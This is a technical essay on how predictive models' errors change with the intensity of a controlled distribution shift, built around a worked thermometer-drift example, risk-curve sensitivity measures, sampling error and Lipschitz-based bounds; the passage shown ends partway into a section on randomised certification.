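# Measuring how model errors vary with the intensity of a controlled distribution shift

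## Shift intensity, residuals and the risk curve

Guarantees of a predictive model's accuracy usually assume that the data it is trained on and the data it is later used on come from the same probability distribution, so that each combination of inputs and outcomes is equally likely in both. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a recommender system trained on users in the United States and then used in countries where tastes differ. They add that no model can cope with test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, so a claim of robustness needs to state the type and degree of shift.

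Many tests compare only two conditions, such as pictures taken in clear weather and pictures taken in fog. In a controlled experiment, the experimenter sets the shift intensity t, where t = 0 means no shift, and records the model's errors as t increases. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) rendered 666 simulated driving scenes in clear air and in fog with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) simulated a drifting sensor by adding an offset to the readings that a forecasting model receives. The offset grows from 0 to 0.75 standard deviations as their severity setting goes from 0 to 1, while the future values to forecast stay the same.

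The choice of units for shift intensity is a convention, but it affects the shape of any curve plotted against intensity. Between light and moderate fog, visibility in the driving scenes falls by 65 metres and the extinction coefficient (the rate at which fog dims light with distance) rises by 0.012 per metre. Between moderate and dense fog, visibility falls by only 50 metres, but the coefficient rises by 0.030 per metre. If errors are linear when plotted against one of these measures, they will be curved when plotted against the other.

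A higher intensity setting does not always make the task harder. The benchmark *INCONVENIENT* (2026) has several severity parameters. For one of them, every method did worse at harsher settings, as hoped. Another parameter scaled a single coefficient up or down. Scaling it up produced no consistent trend on classification tasks, probably because the change also altered the influence of other features. Difficulty therefore has to be measured separately from the intensity the experimenter sets.

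### Residuals, risk and a family of distributions

The residual is the true outcome minus the model's prediction, for one example. If a model predicts 18 degrees for a room that is at 20, the residual is 2. Risk is the average loss over a distribution, and the loss here is the squared residual unless stated otherwise. For a fixed model f, the risk at intensity t is

R(t) = E_t[(Y − f(X))²],

where X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome and E_t for the average over the data at that intensity. R(t) plotted against t is the risk curve. The difference R(t) − R(0) is the performance gap at t.

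This notation presupposes a distribution for every t. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, formally define such a family, indexed by a parameter that is 0 for the training distribution. Their example is a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there is one. Whether a test was ordered helps predict disease because testing depends on who is ill. The parameter has two parts, one that shifts the log-odds of a test for healthy patients and one that does so for sick patients, and the loss of a fixed model becomes a function of those two numbers. If nothing limits them, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, so they require bounds that keep the shifts plausible.

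A change of testing policy is an intervention because it alters one mechanism that generates the data and leaves the others alone. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses umbrellas to show how intervention differs from association. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop it. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2022) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a chosen value and cut it off from its causes, from soft ones, which change how strongly the causes act. Sensor drift is milder than either, since it only adds a constant to the reading.

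### Same examples, fresh samples, or no control

In a paired design the experimenter tests the same examples at every intensity. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, laid synthetic fog of ten densities over the same video frames of drones. The scene, the drone's position and the hand-drawn box around it were identical throughout, so any change in the detector's output came from the fog. The detection score of a model trained in clear weather fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, and most of the loss came in light to moderate fog. Someone who compared only the two ends would find the collapse but not where it sets in. (The fog itself is a rough stand-in: it thickens towards the centre of the image by rule, without any measurement of depth.)

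Pairing also makes it possible to find a failure point, the smallest intensity at which a prediction becomes wrong. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers, using an image generator that gradually adds snow and other changes while the random seed stays fixed. The method works only if the correct answer stays the same as the intensity increases. At strong settings, the generator sometimes destroyed the object instead of just covering it with snow, so the researchers built a filter to remove those pictures.

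Sometimes the experimenter sets t but draws fresh examples at each setting. SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset of more than 2.5 million frames, varies the weather continuously, but Panwar and colleagues point out that it has no paired scenes across calibrated fog levels. The risk curve is still well defined, since risk is an average over a distribution. But each point has its own sampling noise, and the experimenter cannot follow a single example's residual from one intensity to the next.

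Finally, nobody sets t in the field. Real fog comes with changes in light and traffic, and its severity is "recorded rather than chosen", as the *FogDrive* paper puts it. Schölkopf and colleagues place such data between purely observational data and data from known interventions, because something has intervened but the observer does not know what. The analyst then has to infer the intensity, often from a distance between the original and shifted data.

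That inference can be badly wrong. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, compared weekday with weekend traffic, peak with off-peak hours, and one group of road sensors with another. They measured each shift by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. In seven of nine comparisons, two pretrained forecasting models did as well or better on the shifted data, but errors rose by up to 29% on the weekends of one dataset, even though this was that dataset's mildest shift by Wasserstein distance. This is partly because both models rescale their input by its own recent mean and spread. Adding a constant b to all traffic readings therefore leaves the forecast error unchanged, although the Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted readings is |b|. Nine comparisons are few, and the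 rescaling argument covers only models that rescale in this way, but together they show that an inferred intensity cannot simply replace one that an experimenter has set.

### A worked example

A small model with exact answers makes the definitions concrete. It adapts an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on learning relationships that hold across environments. Let X1, e and u be independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and let

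Y = X1 + e

X2 = Y + t + u.

For example, Y could be the temperature of a room, in suitable units. X1 is one of its causes, such as the heating setting, and e is everything else that warms or cools the room. X2 is the reading of a thermometer that has random error u and whose zero has drifted by t. The drift changes only the reading.

Predictor A predicts that Y equals X1, so its residual is e and its risk is 1 at every t. In the original paper, too, the regression on X1 is the only one whose coefficients do not depend on the environment.

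Predictor B is the least-squares fit to both inputs at t = 0, the pair of weights with the lowest risk on unshifted data. Call the weights a and b. Matching the covariances of the inputs with Y gives a + b = 1 and a + 3b = 2, so both weights are one half, and B predicts (X1 + X2)/2. There is also a shorter route. Without drift, X2 − X1 equals e + u, and since e and u have the same variance, the best guess of e is half of that difference. B's residual at intensity t is

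Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = (X1 + e) − (2X1 + e + t + u)/2 = (e − u − t)/2.

The quantity e − u has mean 0 and variance 2, so the mean of (e − u − t)² is 2 + t². Dividing by 4 gives B's risk, 0.5 + t²/4.

| Shift intensity t | Risk of A | Risk of B | Performance gap of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 2.25 |

The error on a single example need not follow the average. Take a room with e = 0.6 and u = −0.2. B's residual is 0.4 without drift, −0.1 at t = 1, −0.6 at t = 2 and −1.1 at t = 3. The error shrinks at first because a little drift offsets it. The residual sensitivity is the change in an example's residual per unit of t with everything else held fixed. It is the same for every room, −0.5 for B and 0 for A. In more complex models it varies, and a Lipschitz constant bounds its magnitude.

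Any nonzero weight on X2 makes the residual depend on the drift. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) uses a similar model with many variables. There, likewise, a predictor that uses only the invariant inputs, with the correct weights, has an expected squared error of 1 in every environment, but using any of the other inputs makes the error depend on the environment.

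The example also shows that unpaired tests need more rooms. Suppose a tester wants to estimate B's performance gap at t = 1. If the tester uses the same rooms at both intensities, the difference between the squared residuals has a variance of 0.5 per room. With fresh rooms at each intensity, the variance is 1.5, so the tester needs three times as many rooms per intensity for the same precision. At t = 0.1, the tester needs about 200 times as many. For A, a paired test gives a gap of exactly zero, but with two fresh samples of 100 rooms the estimated gap could easily be 0.2 in either direction.

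### One test, an average, or the whole curve

A tester who compares the predictors only at t = 1 finds a risk of 0.75 for B and 1 for A, and chooses B. Averaging over t = 0, 1 and 2 leads to the same choice, since B's mean risk is 0.92 and A's is 1. But the risk curves cross at t = 1.41, where 0.5 + t²/4 = 1, and at t = 2 A is clearly better, with a risk of 1 against 1.5 for B. Adding t = 3 to the average raises B's mean risk to 1.38 and reverses the choice, so the choice depends on the range of intensities tested.

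Benchmarks also have to set a maximum shift intensity. The standard deviation of X2 is 1.73 in this example, so the drift range that Windmann and colleagues use would end at t = 1.30 for the thermometer. B would perform better at every intensity tested, and the crossing would lie just outside the range. The researchers state that they chose their endpoints for comparability across datasets and did not estimate them from faults in the field.

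Ranking by the performance gap instead of the risk misleads in the opposite direction. At t = 1 the gap is 0 for A and 0.25 for B, although B is still more accurate. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory prediction, warns that a weak predictor may degrade little because it performed poorly to begin with. The benchmark therefore scores performance against a naive baseline separately from stability under shift. In the extreme case, a predictor that always answers 0 has a gap of 0 at every t, but its risk is always 2, which is worse than A's everywhere and worse than B's up to t = 2.45.

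A is not necessarily the prudent choice. Thams and colleagues argue that predictors designed to withstand arbitrarily large shifts can be too conservative when real shifts are limited. If the thermometer never drifts beyond 1.41, B has the lower risk throughout. Someone who knew the drift could subtract it from the reading and get the best possible risk, which is 0.5 at every t. The excess over that risk is a constant 0.5 for A and t²/4 for B. Fog is a harder case because it destroys information, so the best possible risk may rise as well.

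This example was built to contain a crossing, so experiments are needed to show whether trained models behave the same way. Early evidence is mixed. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, added noise to images of digits in ten steps and selected the models that did best at step four. At step five, the average accuracy of those models had dropped by more than 10%, and models that led under mild noise often did significantly worse than others under strong noise. Dünkel and colleagues likewise found that rankings among more than 40 classifiers can change with the scale of the shift. However, Bishi and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy under shift follows accuracy without it. Where that holds, a single test at t = 0 may rank the models well enough. It is still unclear how often risk curves cross within the range of shifts a model will meet,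 and how few measurements are enough to find out.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Mathematical results can cover intensities that nobody has tested, as long as their assumptions hold there. Graded edits to images and text make it easy to measure a whole risk curve on paired examples, though an edit may not closely match the change it imitates.

In physical systems and simulators, an experimenter can change a cause and let its effects follow. *MultiEcho* (2026) does this on a large scale, with 268,506 saved runs of frozen models. Each comparison varies only the condition of interest and defines the response as the difference from a reference run. Results from a simulator apply to the real system only to the extent that the simulator resembles it.

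Training experiments vary the model instead of the data, for instance by adding a penalty that yields predictors between A and B. They can show whether a flatter curve is attainable and how much performance is lost at t = 0. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a drone detector on foggy as well as clear images, and it did better at every fog level but lost 9.1% of its clear-sky accuracy. Only natural shifts can show whether a ranking from a controlled sweep holds when nobody controls the shift's intensity, but they are the hardest to interpret because several things usually change at once.

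## Slopes, Lipschitz constants and other measures of sensitivity

When the thermometer in the running example drifts by one unit, every residual of predictor B moves by half a unit. Yet the slope of B's risk curve at t = 0 is zero, because risk is the average of the squared residuals. Anyone who calls a model sensitive to a shift therefore needs to state which quantity changes and over what range of intensities.

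The table gives six measures for predictor A, which uses only the heating setting, and predictor B, which averages the heating setting and the thermometer reading. In the formulas, r(t) is the residual of one example at intensity t, h is the gap between two tested intensities, T is the upper end of the range, and c is a limit on the risk.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
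| Residual sensitivity | size of dr/dt | 0 | 0.5 in every room | How far does one example's residual move? |
| Slope of the risk | R′(t) | 0 | t/2 | How fast does average error rise at this intensity? |
| Secant slope | [R(t + h) − R(t)]/h | 0 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 (steps of 1 from t = 0 to 3) | How much does average error rise per unit between two tests? |
| Largest slope on [0, 3] | largest size of R′(t) | 0 | 1.5 | How fast does average error rise at worst? |
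| Average height on [0, 2] | (1/T) ∫ R(t) dt from 0 to T | 1 | 0.83 | How large is the error over the whole range? |
| Failure point for c = 1 | t at which R(t) passes c | none | 1.41 | How much shift can the model take? |

### From residuals to risk

The slope of the risk follows from the residuals by the chain rule. Since R(t) is the average of r(t)²,

R′(t) = 2 E[r(t) · r′(t)].

For B, r′(t) is −1/2 in every room, so R′(t) equals minus the average residual, and its value is t/2. At t = 0 the residuals average zero. As drift begins, the error shrinks in a room with a residual of 0.4 and grows in a room with a residual of −0.4, and the two changes cancel to first order. The same happens to any linear least-squares model with an intercept when a constant offset is added to one of its inputs, because its residuals average zero on the training distribution. For these models, the risk under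 a very mild offset is a poor guide to the risk under a stronger one.

The curvature is more informative in that case. Thams and colleagues approximate the risk near t = 0 from its first two derivatives, which they call the shift gradient and the shift Hessian:

R(t) ≈ R(0) + R′(0)t + R″(0)t²/2.

For B, the first derivative at 0 is 0 and the second is 1/2, so the formula gives 0.5 + t²/4, which is B's exact risk. They describe a linear-Gaussian model for which the formula is also exact. In other cases it is an approximation that is more accurate for smaller shifts.

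A secant slope is the average slope between two tested points. On B's quadratic curve, it equals the slope halfway between them. The first secant slope, 0.25, therefore matches the curve's slope at t = 0.5 but not at either tested point, where the slopes are 0 and 0.5.

The Lipschitz constant of the risk curve on a range is its largest slope there. For B on [0, 3] it is 1.5, reached at the far end of the range, while the largest of the three secant slopes is 1.25. On [0, 10] it would be 5, and over all t there is no finite constant, so a Lipschitz constant for the risk means little unless the range is stated. B's residuals, however, have a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 on every range.

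### Average height and failure points

The average height of B's curve on [0, 2] is 0.83. The plain mean of its risks at t = 0, 1 and 2 was 0.92, because equal weights give the endpoints too much influence. The trapezoidal rule, which gives each endpoint half the weight of the middle point, gives a closer 0.875. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, fit a smooth falling curve to the measured accuracies of image classifiers and take the area under it. Similarly, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, approximate the integral of a classifier's confidence in the right answer over the size of worst-case changes, the ones an attacker would choose.

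Averaging over intensities can still conceal that two models' error curves cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested classifiers of small colour pictures against worst-case changes of three sizes. Among four models trained for robustness, the one trained on attacked pictures had the lowest error at the smallest size (38%) and the highest at the largest (92%). They also prove that, for any two separate sets of sizes, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is better throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. We therefore cannot infer how models rank at other intensities from their ranking at the tested ones unless something constrains the curves. Of 22 papers on such attacks from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a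 single size.

To find a failure point, the user first sets a limit on acceptable risk. Yu and colleagues consider measures of this kind more intuitive than worst-case risk, for which the user must choose the size of the shift in advance. The ranking of A and B depends on the limit. With a limit of 1, B fails at t = 1.41 and A never fails. With a limit of 0.9, B fails at t = 1.26, but A is over the limit from the start.

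The average height of the accuracy curve is related to the failure points of individual examples. If no example recovers once it has failed, the area under the curve up to T equals the average failure point, with later failures counted as T.

In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) search for the smallest perturbation of the data distribution that raises the risk to the limit. The perturbation may move examples, change their weights, or both, and it can be much smaller than the failure point for a single known shift. Suppose an adversary may alter each thermometer reading separately. The smallest change that raises B's risk from 0.5 to 1 pushes every reading in the direction that enlarges that room's existing error, in proportion to the error. The root-mean-square residual has to rise from 0.71 to 1. Since B gives the reading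 a weight of one half, the root-mean-square change in the readings is 0.29/0.5, or 0.59. A common drift has to reach 1.41, because it reduces the error in some rooms while increasing it in others.

Neither number measures how likely such a change is. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026), which presents a framework for hypothesis tests, gives the same warning about its "stability radius", the smallest perturbation that reverses a conclusion.

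### Insensitive but useless models

If low sensitivity were the only aim, the predictor that always answers 0 would be ideal, despite its risk of 2.

Milder versions of the problem are harder to spot. Halving all of B's predictions halves its residual sensitivity to 0.25, although the model has gained no information about the drift. Its risk becomes 0.875 + t²/16, which is higher than B's at every t below 1.41. *Learning from Interval Targets* (2025) includes an experiment with neural networks whose output could change by at most m times the change in their input. With a very small m, the networks performed poorly on every dataset. Performance improved as m rose, and on some datasets it declined again when m became too large. Limiting the response to any change of input is a broader restriction than requiring low sensitivity to one shift, but too much flatness worsens performance in both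 cases.

The remedy is to report the level of error along with sensitivity, for instance R(0) next to the slope. Average height and the failure point already reflect the level. For example, the predictor that always answers 0 has an average height of 2 and exceeds a risk limit of 1 before any shift.

### Outcomes that become noisier

Suppose the task is to predict the room's temperature an hour later, and an unpredictable disturbance with variance t² arrives during that hour. A's risk is then 1 + t² and B's is 0.5 + 1.25t². A's risk curve now has a slope of 2t, although A ignores the drifting thermometer and makes the same predictions as before. The disturbance adds t² to every predictor's risk, so the slope partly measures the task rather than the model.

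The disturbance also raises the best possible risk, from 0.5 to 0.5 + t². Excess risk subtracts the best possible risk, so it removes the rise shared by A and B. A's excess risk stays at 0.5, and B's is t²/4.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, show that noise can reverse a choice between models. In their example, the number to be guessed is always 0.1 under one distribution, and 0 or 1 with equal probability under the other. The candidates are constant guesses of 0.3 and 0.6. The larger of the two risks is 0.29 for the guess of 0.3 and 0.26 for the guess of 0.6, so minimising the worst risk selects 0.6. But noise adds 0.25 to the risk of any guess under the second distribution. Without it, the guess of 0.3 has an excess risk of 0.04 under both distributions, while the guess of 0.6 has 0.25 under the first and 0.01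 under the second, so minimising the worst excess risk selects 0.3. (Agarwal and Zhang subtract the risk of the better candidate under each distribution instead of the best possible risk, which leads to the same choice.) *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) includes a related proof that when noise differs between environments, minimising the largest mean squared error can amount to fitting the noisiest environment alone.

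Excess risk is hard to estimate on real data because the best possible risk is usually unknown, whereas in the thermometer example it follows from the algebra. An analyst can train a new model at each intensity and use its risk as a stand-in. That model will rarely be the best possible, so the stand-in tends to be too high and the estimated excess too low.

Minimising the worst excess is not always sensible either. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, one candidate has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 under two distributions, and another has risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second looks clearly better, but the rule picks the first. This is because a third candidate has a risk of 0 under the first distribution, which makes the worst excess 0.5 for the first candidate and just over 0.5 for the second. Excess risk is useful for judging how well a model copes with a shift, but whether to rely on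 the model at a given intensity still depends on its total risk, since errors from noise affect users too.

### Changing the units of intensity

Changing the units of intensity changes a curve's slopes as well as its shape. If an experimenter replaces t with another scale s = g(t), the slope per unit of s is R′(t)/g′(t). At any one intensity, the change divides every model's slope by the same number, so the ratio of two models' slopes stays the same. A linear change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, has the same divisor at every intensity and cannot affect any ranking. When the change is nonlinear, the divisor varies with intensity, so the ranking of two models by largest slope can reverse if they are steepest at different intensities.

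Suppose the risk of an invented model C rises by exactly 1 per unit of t. Between t = 1 and t = 3, the largest slope is 1.5 for B and 1 for C, so B appears more sensitive. Suppose we instead measure the drift by its square, s = t², as one might describe noise by its variance instead of its standard deviation. This divides each slope by 2t. B's slope becomes 0.25 everywhere, while C's becomes 1/(2t), which is largest at t = 1, where it equals 0.5. C now appears more sensitive. At t = 2, the two models have equal slopes on either scale.

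Average height also depends on the scale. Over drifts from t = 0 to t = 2, B's average is 0.83 in units of t but exactly 1 in units of t², which ties it with A, because equal steps in t² give more weight to strong drift. The failure point is the same drift on both scales, written as 1.41 in t and 2 in t², so models fail in the same order.

Evaluators can answer this objection by choosing the scale for a reason and stating it before the test. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* likewise treats the coordinates and the measure of distance as part of the scientific specification. Shen and colleagues based their scale on human vision, because the same brightness setting can make objects harder to see in a bright picture and easier to see in a dark one. They use an image-quality formula to estimate how much visual information a corruption removes, from 0 for the original image to 1 for complete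 distortion, and average accuracy evenly over that scale. The formula works only for changes to pixels, so other shifts, such as rotations, would need a different one.

Units are harder to handle for worst-case perturbations, because changing them can affect each model's error curve differently. The size of a change to many pixels can be measured as the sum of the individual changes, the root of the sum of their squares, or the largest of them. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) prove in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that switching between these measures only stretches or compresses a linear classifier's error curve, by a factor that depends on the classifier's weights. Risse and colleagues point out that the curves of two linear classifiers can therefore cross under one measure and not under another. If a classifier's boundary is curved, the shape of its error curve can also change. Göpfert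 and colleagues construct points that all fail at the same distance under the root-sum-of-squares measure but at different distances under the other two.

### Between the tested intensities

A sweep covers finitely many intensities, and the results at those intensities do not determine the slope. Khan and Bondi-Kelly (2026) prove this in *Tangent Schrödinger Bridge Matching* for models of random physical systems with adjustable parameters. They show that for any finite list of parameter values, there are smooth families of outcome distributions that agree at every value on the list, but whose mean outcomes have arbitrarily different derivatives at any chosen value on it (Proposition 1).

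The proof is by construction. For a single parameter t with tested values t₁, …, tₖ, let

q(t) = (t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₖ).

The function q(t) is zero at each tested intensity tᵢ, but its slope there is nonzero. Adding a·q(t) to the outcome leaves the distribution at every tested intensity unchanged but changes the slope of the mean at tᵢ by a·q′(tᵢ). Since a can be any number, the slope can change by any amount. Collecting more data at the same intensities does not help determine the slope, because the distributions there are the same for every a.

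The same argument applies to risk. Suppose the thermometer's true drift at setting t is t + a sin(2πt) instead of t. The sine is zero at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so every reading and every risk in the sweep stays the same. But the slope of B's risk at t = 1 becomes (1 + 2πa)/2, which is 2.07 for a = 0.5 and −1.07 for a = −0.5, compared with 0.5 in the original example.

Khan and Bondi-Kelly simulated a system with a sine term of this kind and trained models on its outcomes only at parameter values of −1, 0 and 1. Across that range, the models that received the parameter as an input had a relative error of about 0.87 in their predicted responses, where predicting no response at all would give an error of 1. When they also trained a model on the true derivatives, the error fell to 0.05.

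A smoothness assumption limits the ambiguity. Khan and Bondi-Kelly note that their construction places no common upper bound on the derivatives. If the slope of a risk curve can change by at most M per unit of t, a secant over a step h differs from the slope at either end by at most Mh/2. For B, M is 0.5, so with h = 1 the limit is 0.25, which is exactly the error of its secants. Measuring the slope directly at each tested point still requires an assumption, because the square of q is zero and flat at every tested value but not zero in between. Khan and Bondi-Kelly also show that if the error in the slope is at most ε at the tested points and changes by at most L per unit, it is at most ε + Ld at a distance d from the nearest tested point.

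Such limits need evidence from outside the sweep. Rapid fluctuations in a thermometer's drift are physically implausible, but a sensor that switches off at some threshold could easily cause a jump.

If a curve is differentiable and its values at the tested points are known exactly, its slope equals the secant slope somewhere between any two tests. Its largest slope is therefore at least as large as the largest secant slope, without any numerical limit being assumed. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) estimates an unknown Lipschitz constant using the smallest constant consistent with the data, and proves that under its assumptions the estimate converges to the true value as data accumulate. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that while some points remain untested, one can construct a lower confidence bound for the constant but cannot estimate an upper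 one.

### Sampling error, pairing and the size of the step

Measured risks also contain sampling error, and dividing by a small step magnifies it. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, and a tester draws 1,000 independent examples at each of two intensities 0.1 apart. Each measured accuracy has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/1,000, or 0.00016. The difference between them has twice that variance and a standard error of 0.018. Dividing by 0.1 gives a standard error of about 0.18 for the slope. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.35, to either side of the estimate. The tester would usually fail to detect a true drop of two percentage points between the intensities, which is a slope of −0.2. Reducing the slope's standard error to 0.05 would take about 13 times as many examples.

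A paired design estimates the slope more precisely because only examples whose result changes add noise. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmful flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, from corrections, where a wrong answer becomes right. The fall in accuracy is the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections. Suppose 1,000 images produce 30 harmful flips and 10 corrections. Accuracy falls by 0.02, and the variance of the per-image change in correctness is 0.04 − 0.02², or 0.0396. The standard error of the slope is then 0.063, about a third of the unpaired figure, and the 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.32 to −0.08. With 120 harmful flips and 100 corrections, accuracy falls by the same amount, but the standard error is 0.15, so pairing helps little.

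*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) gives the general formula. If the results at both intensities have the same variance, pairing multiplies the variance of their difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two results for the same example. Two guides to testing language models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), recommend paired comparisons when two models answer the same questions, and the same arithmetic applies to one model at two intensities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* also gives a standard error for questions in related groups. Frames from the same video, as in the drone experiment, are not independent, so they need a similar correction.

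In a simulator, the experimenter can reuse the random numbers as well as the examples. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) describes this technique, usually called common random numbers. Khan and Bondi-Kelly used it to estimate how a simulated fluid responds to a change in viscosity. They ran the simulator with the parameter set 0.03 above and 0.03 below its chosen value, using the same random forcing, then divided the difference by 0.06 and averaged over many pairs of runs.

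The best step size depends on whether the tester measures the same rooms at both intensities. For B at t = 0, the true slope is 0 but a secant over a step h averages h/4, so a smaller step reduces the bias. With n fresh rooms at each intensity, the variance of the secant is (1/h² + 1/2)/n, which grows rapidly as h shrinks. For n = 1,000, a step of about 0.36 minimizes the root-mean-square error, at 0.13. If the tester measures the same rooms at both intensities, the variance is 1/(2n) for every step, so a tiny step reduces the error to about 0.02.

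Pairing helps less when each result is simply right or wrong. Fewer examples flip as the step h shrinks, and the variance of a paired slope typically grows like 1/h, which is still slower than the 1/h² of independent samples. *An Efficient Finite Difference Method for Parameter Sensitivities* (2011) reports the same two rates for simulations of systems that jump randomly between states. It uses a centred difference, with one run half a step above the point of interest and one half a step below. The bias then shrinks with the square of the step, whereas the bias of a one-sided difference shrinks in proportion to the step. *A general-purpose multi-path stacked coupling for stochastic reaction networks* (2026) gives a general treatment in which the estimators differ only in how quickly the bias falls and how the variance changes as the step shrinks. In an example from *Uncertainty quantification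 for generalized Langevin dynamics* (2016), with a step of 0.1, cutting the statistical error tenfold takes 10,000 independent samples but only 100 with shared random numbers.

### The steepest of many noisy secants

Suppose a classifier's accuracy is exactly 0.8 at eleven intensities from 0 to 1, so all ten true secants are zero. With 1,000 fresh examples per level, each measured secant has a standard error of 0.18, and some will look steep by chance. If the ten were independent and normally distributed, the steepest apparent fall would average 1.54 standard errors, or 0.28 per unit of t. Neighbouring secants share a measured accuracy, so they are negatively correlated, which raises the average somewhat. In general, the expected value of the largest measured secant is at least as large as the largest true one, by Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function.

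A coarse grid therefore makes the largest slope look too small, as with B's 1.25 instead of 1.5, while noise makes it look too large, and the two errors need not cancel. Halving the spacing to 0.05 reduces the first error, but with 1,000 fresh examples per level it doubles the standard error of each secant to 0.36. The steepest of twenty such secants would average about 0.67 even if the true curve were flat.

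*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses the triangle inequality to derive an estimate that corrects for noise with a known bound. In the same way, if each measured risk is off by at most ε, the true change between two tests is at least the measured change minus 2ε. Sampling error has no hard bound, so the tester has to use confidence limits instead. For 95% confidence in all ten secants at once, the tester can subtract 2.58 standard errors from the size of each apparent fall before taking the largest. For a single secant chosen in advance, 1.64 would be enough. In the flat example, a fall has to exceed 0.46 per unit before it counts as evidence of any slope.

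Alternatively, the tester can use half of the examples to find the steepest step and the other half to measure its secant. This estimate of the secant has no selection bias but is noisier because it uses only half the data. In a paired design, each example has to stay in the same half at every intensity, or the selection bias will return.

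## Theory: bounds and estimates that need no shifted data

Drawing a risk curve requires data at every intensity it covers. Data from the shifted intensities often don't exist yet, because the thermometers have not drifted or the hospital has not changed its testing policy. Most of the methods below use only data from t = 0 and replace the missing data with an assumption about either how fast the loss can change or which part of the data-generating process will shift. Broad assumptions give guarantees that cover many shifts at once but may be far from the actual risk, while narrower ones can give close estimates of the risk for a single kind of shift.

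### The Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound

If the loss is L-Lipschitz, it differs between two examples by at most L times the distance between them. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound, the risks on two distributions then differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions.

The proof takes a few lines. Pair each example Z from the original distribution with an example Z′ from the shifted one, in any way that leaves both distributions intact. Then

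|E[ℓ(Z′)] − E[ℓ(Z)]| ≤ E|ℓ(Z′) − ℓ(Z)| ≤ L · E[d(Z, Z′)].

The first step holds because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, and the second follows from the Lipschitz assumption. The left-hand side does not depend on the pairing, so we can choose the pairing with the smallest average distance. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance.

The squared loss is not Lipschitz, because it gets steeper without limit as the residual grows. To test the bound on predictor B we therefore use the absolute loss. B's residual at drift t is normal with mean −t/2 and variance 1/2, so its mean absolute error is

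0.56 · exp(−t²/4) + (t/2) · erf(t/2),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The formula gives 0.56 at t = 0 and 1.05 at t = 2, an increase of 0.49. The drift moves every reading by 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 2. B gives the reading a weight of one half, so L is 0.5 and the bound is 1.

The bound is about twice the actual increase because it also covers worse shifts of the same size. If someone moved each reading by 2 in whichever direction increased that room's error, the mean absolute error would rise by exactly 1. A drift shared by all rooms reduces the error in some of them, but in fewer as t grows, so the difference between the bound and the actual increase settles at 0.56.

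For squared loss, the root-mean-square residual can similarly rise by at most L times the root-mean-square change in the readings. For B, it starts at 0.71, so at t = 2 it is at most 1.71. The risk is therefore at most 2.91, and its actual value is 1.5.

The bound also depends on which variables the distance covers, so a tester who knows which ones will stay fixed can get a tighter bound. If only the thermometer reading can move, L is 0.5. If the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one across heating setting, reading and room temperature, L rises to 1.22 (the square root of 1.5). The Wasserstein distance is still 2, so the bound becomes 2.45.

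For neural networks, the problem is usually the constant L, which must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere, even among inputs that never occur. Finding that slope exactly is rarely feasible, so a common substitute is to multiply the constants of the layers. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, although the network may never be that steep. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) remark in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that the constants of deep networks become extremely large. Accuracy has no finite constant, since an arbitrarily small change in the input can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

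### A certificate for randomised models

Their remedy is to randomise the model. Before each prediction, the system replaces the input with a random variant, for example by adding noise, and the original network classifies that variant. Two similar inputs produce nearly the same range of variants, so their chances of a correct answer are nearly the same, however erratic the network is.

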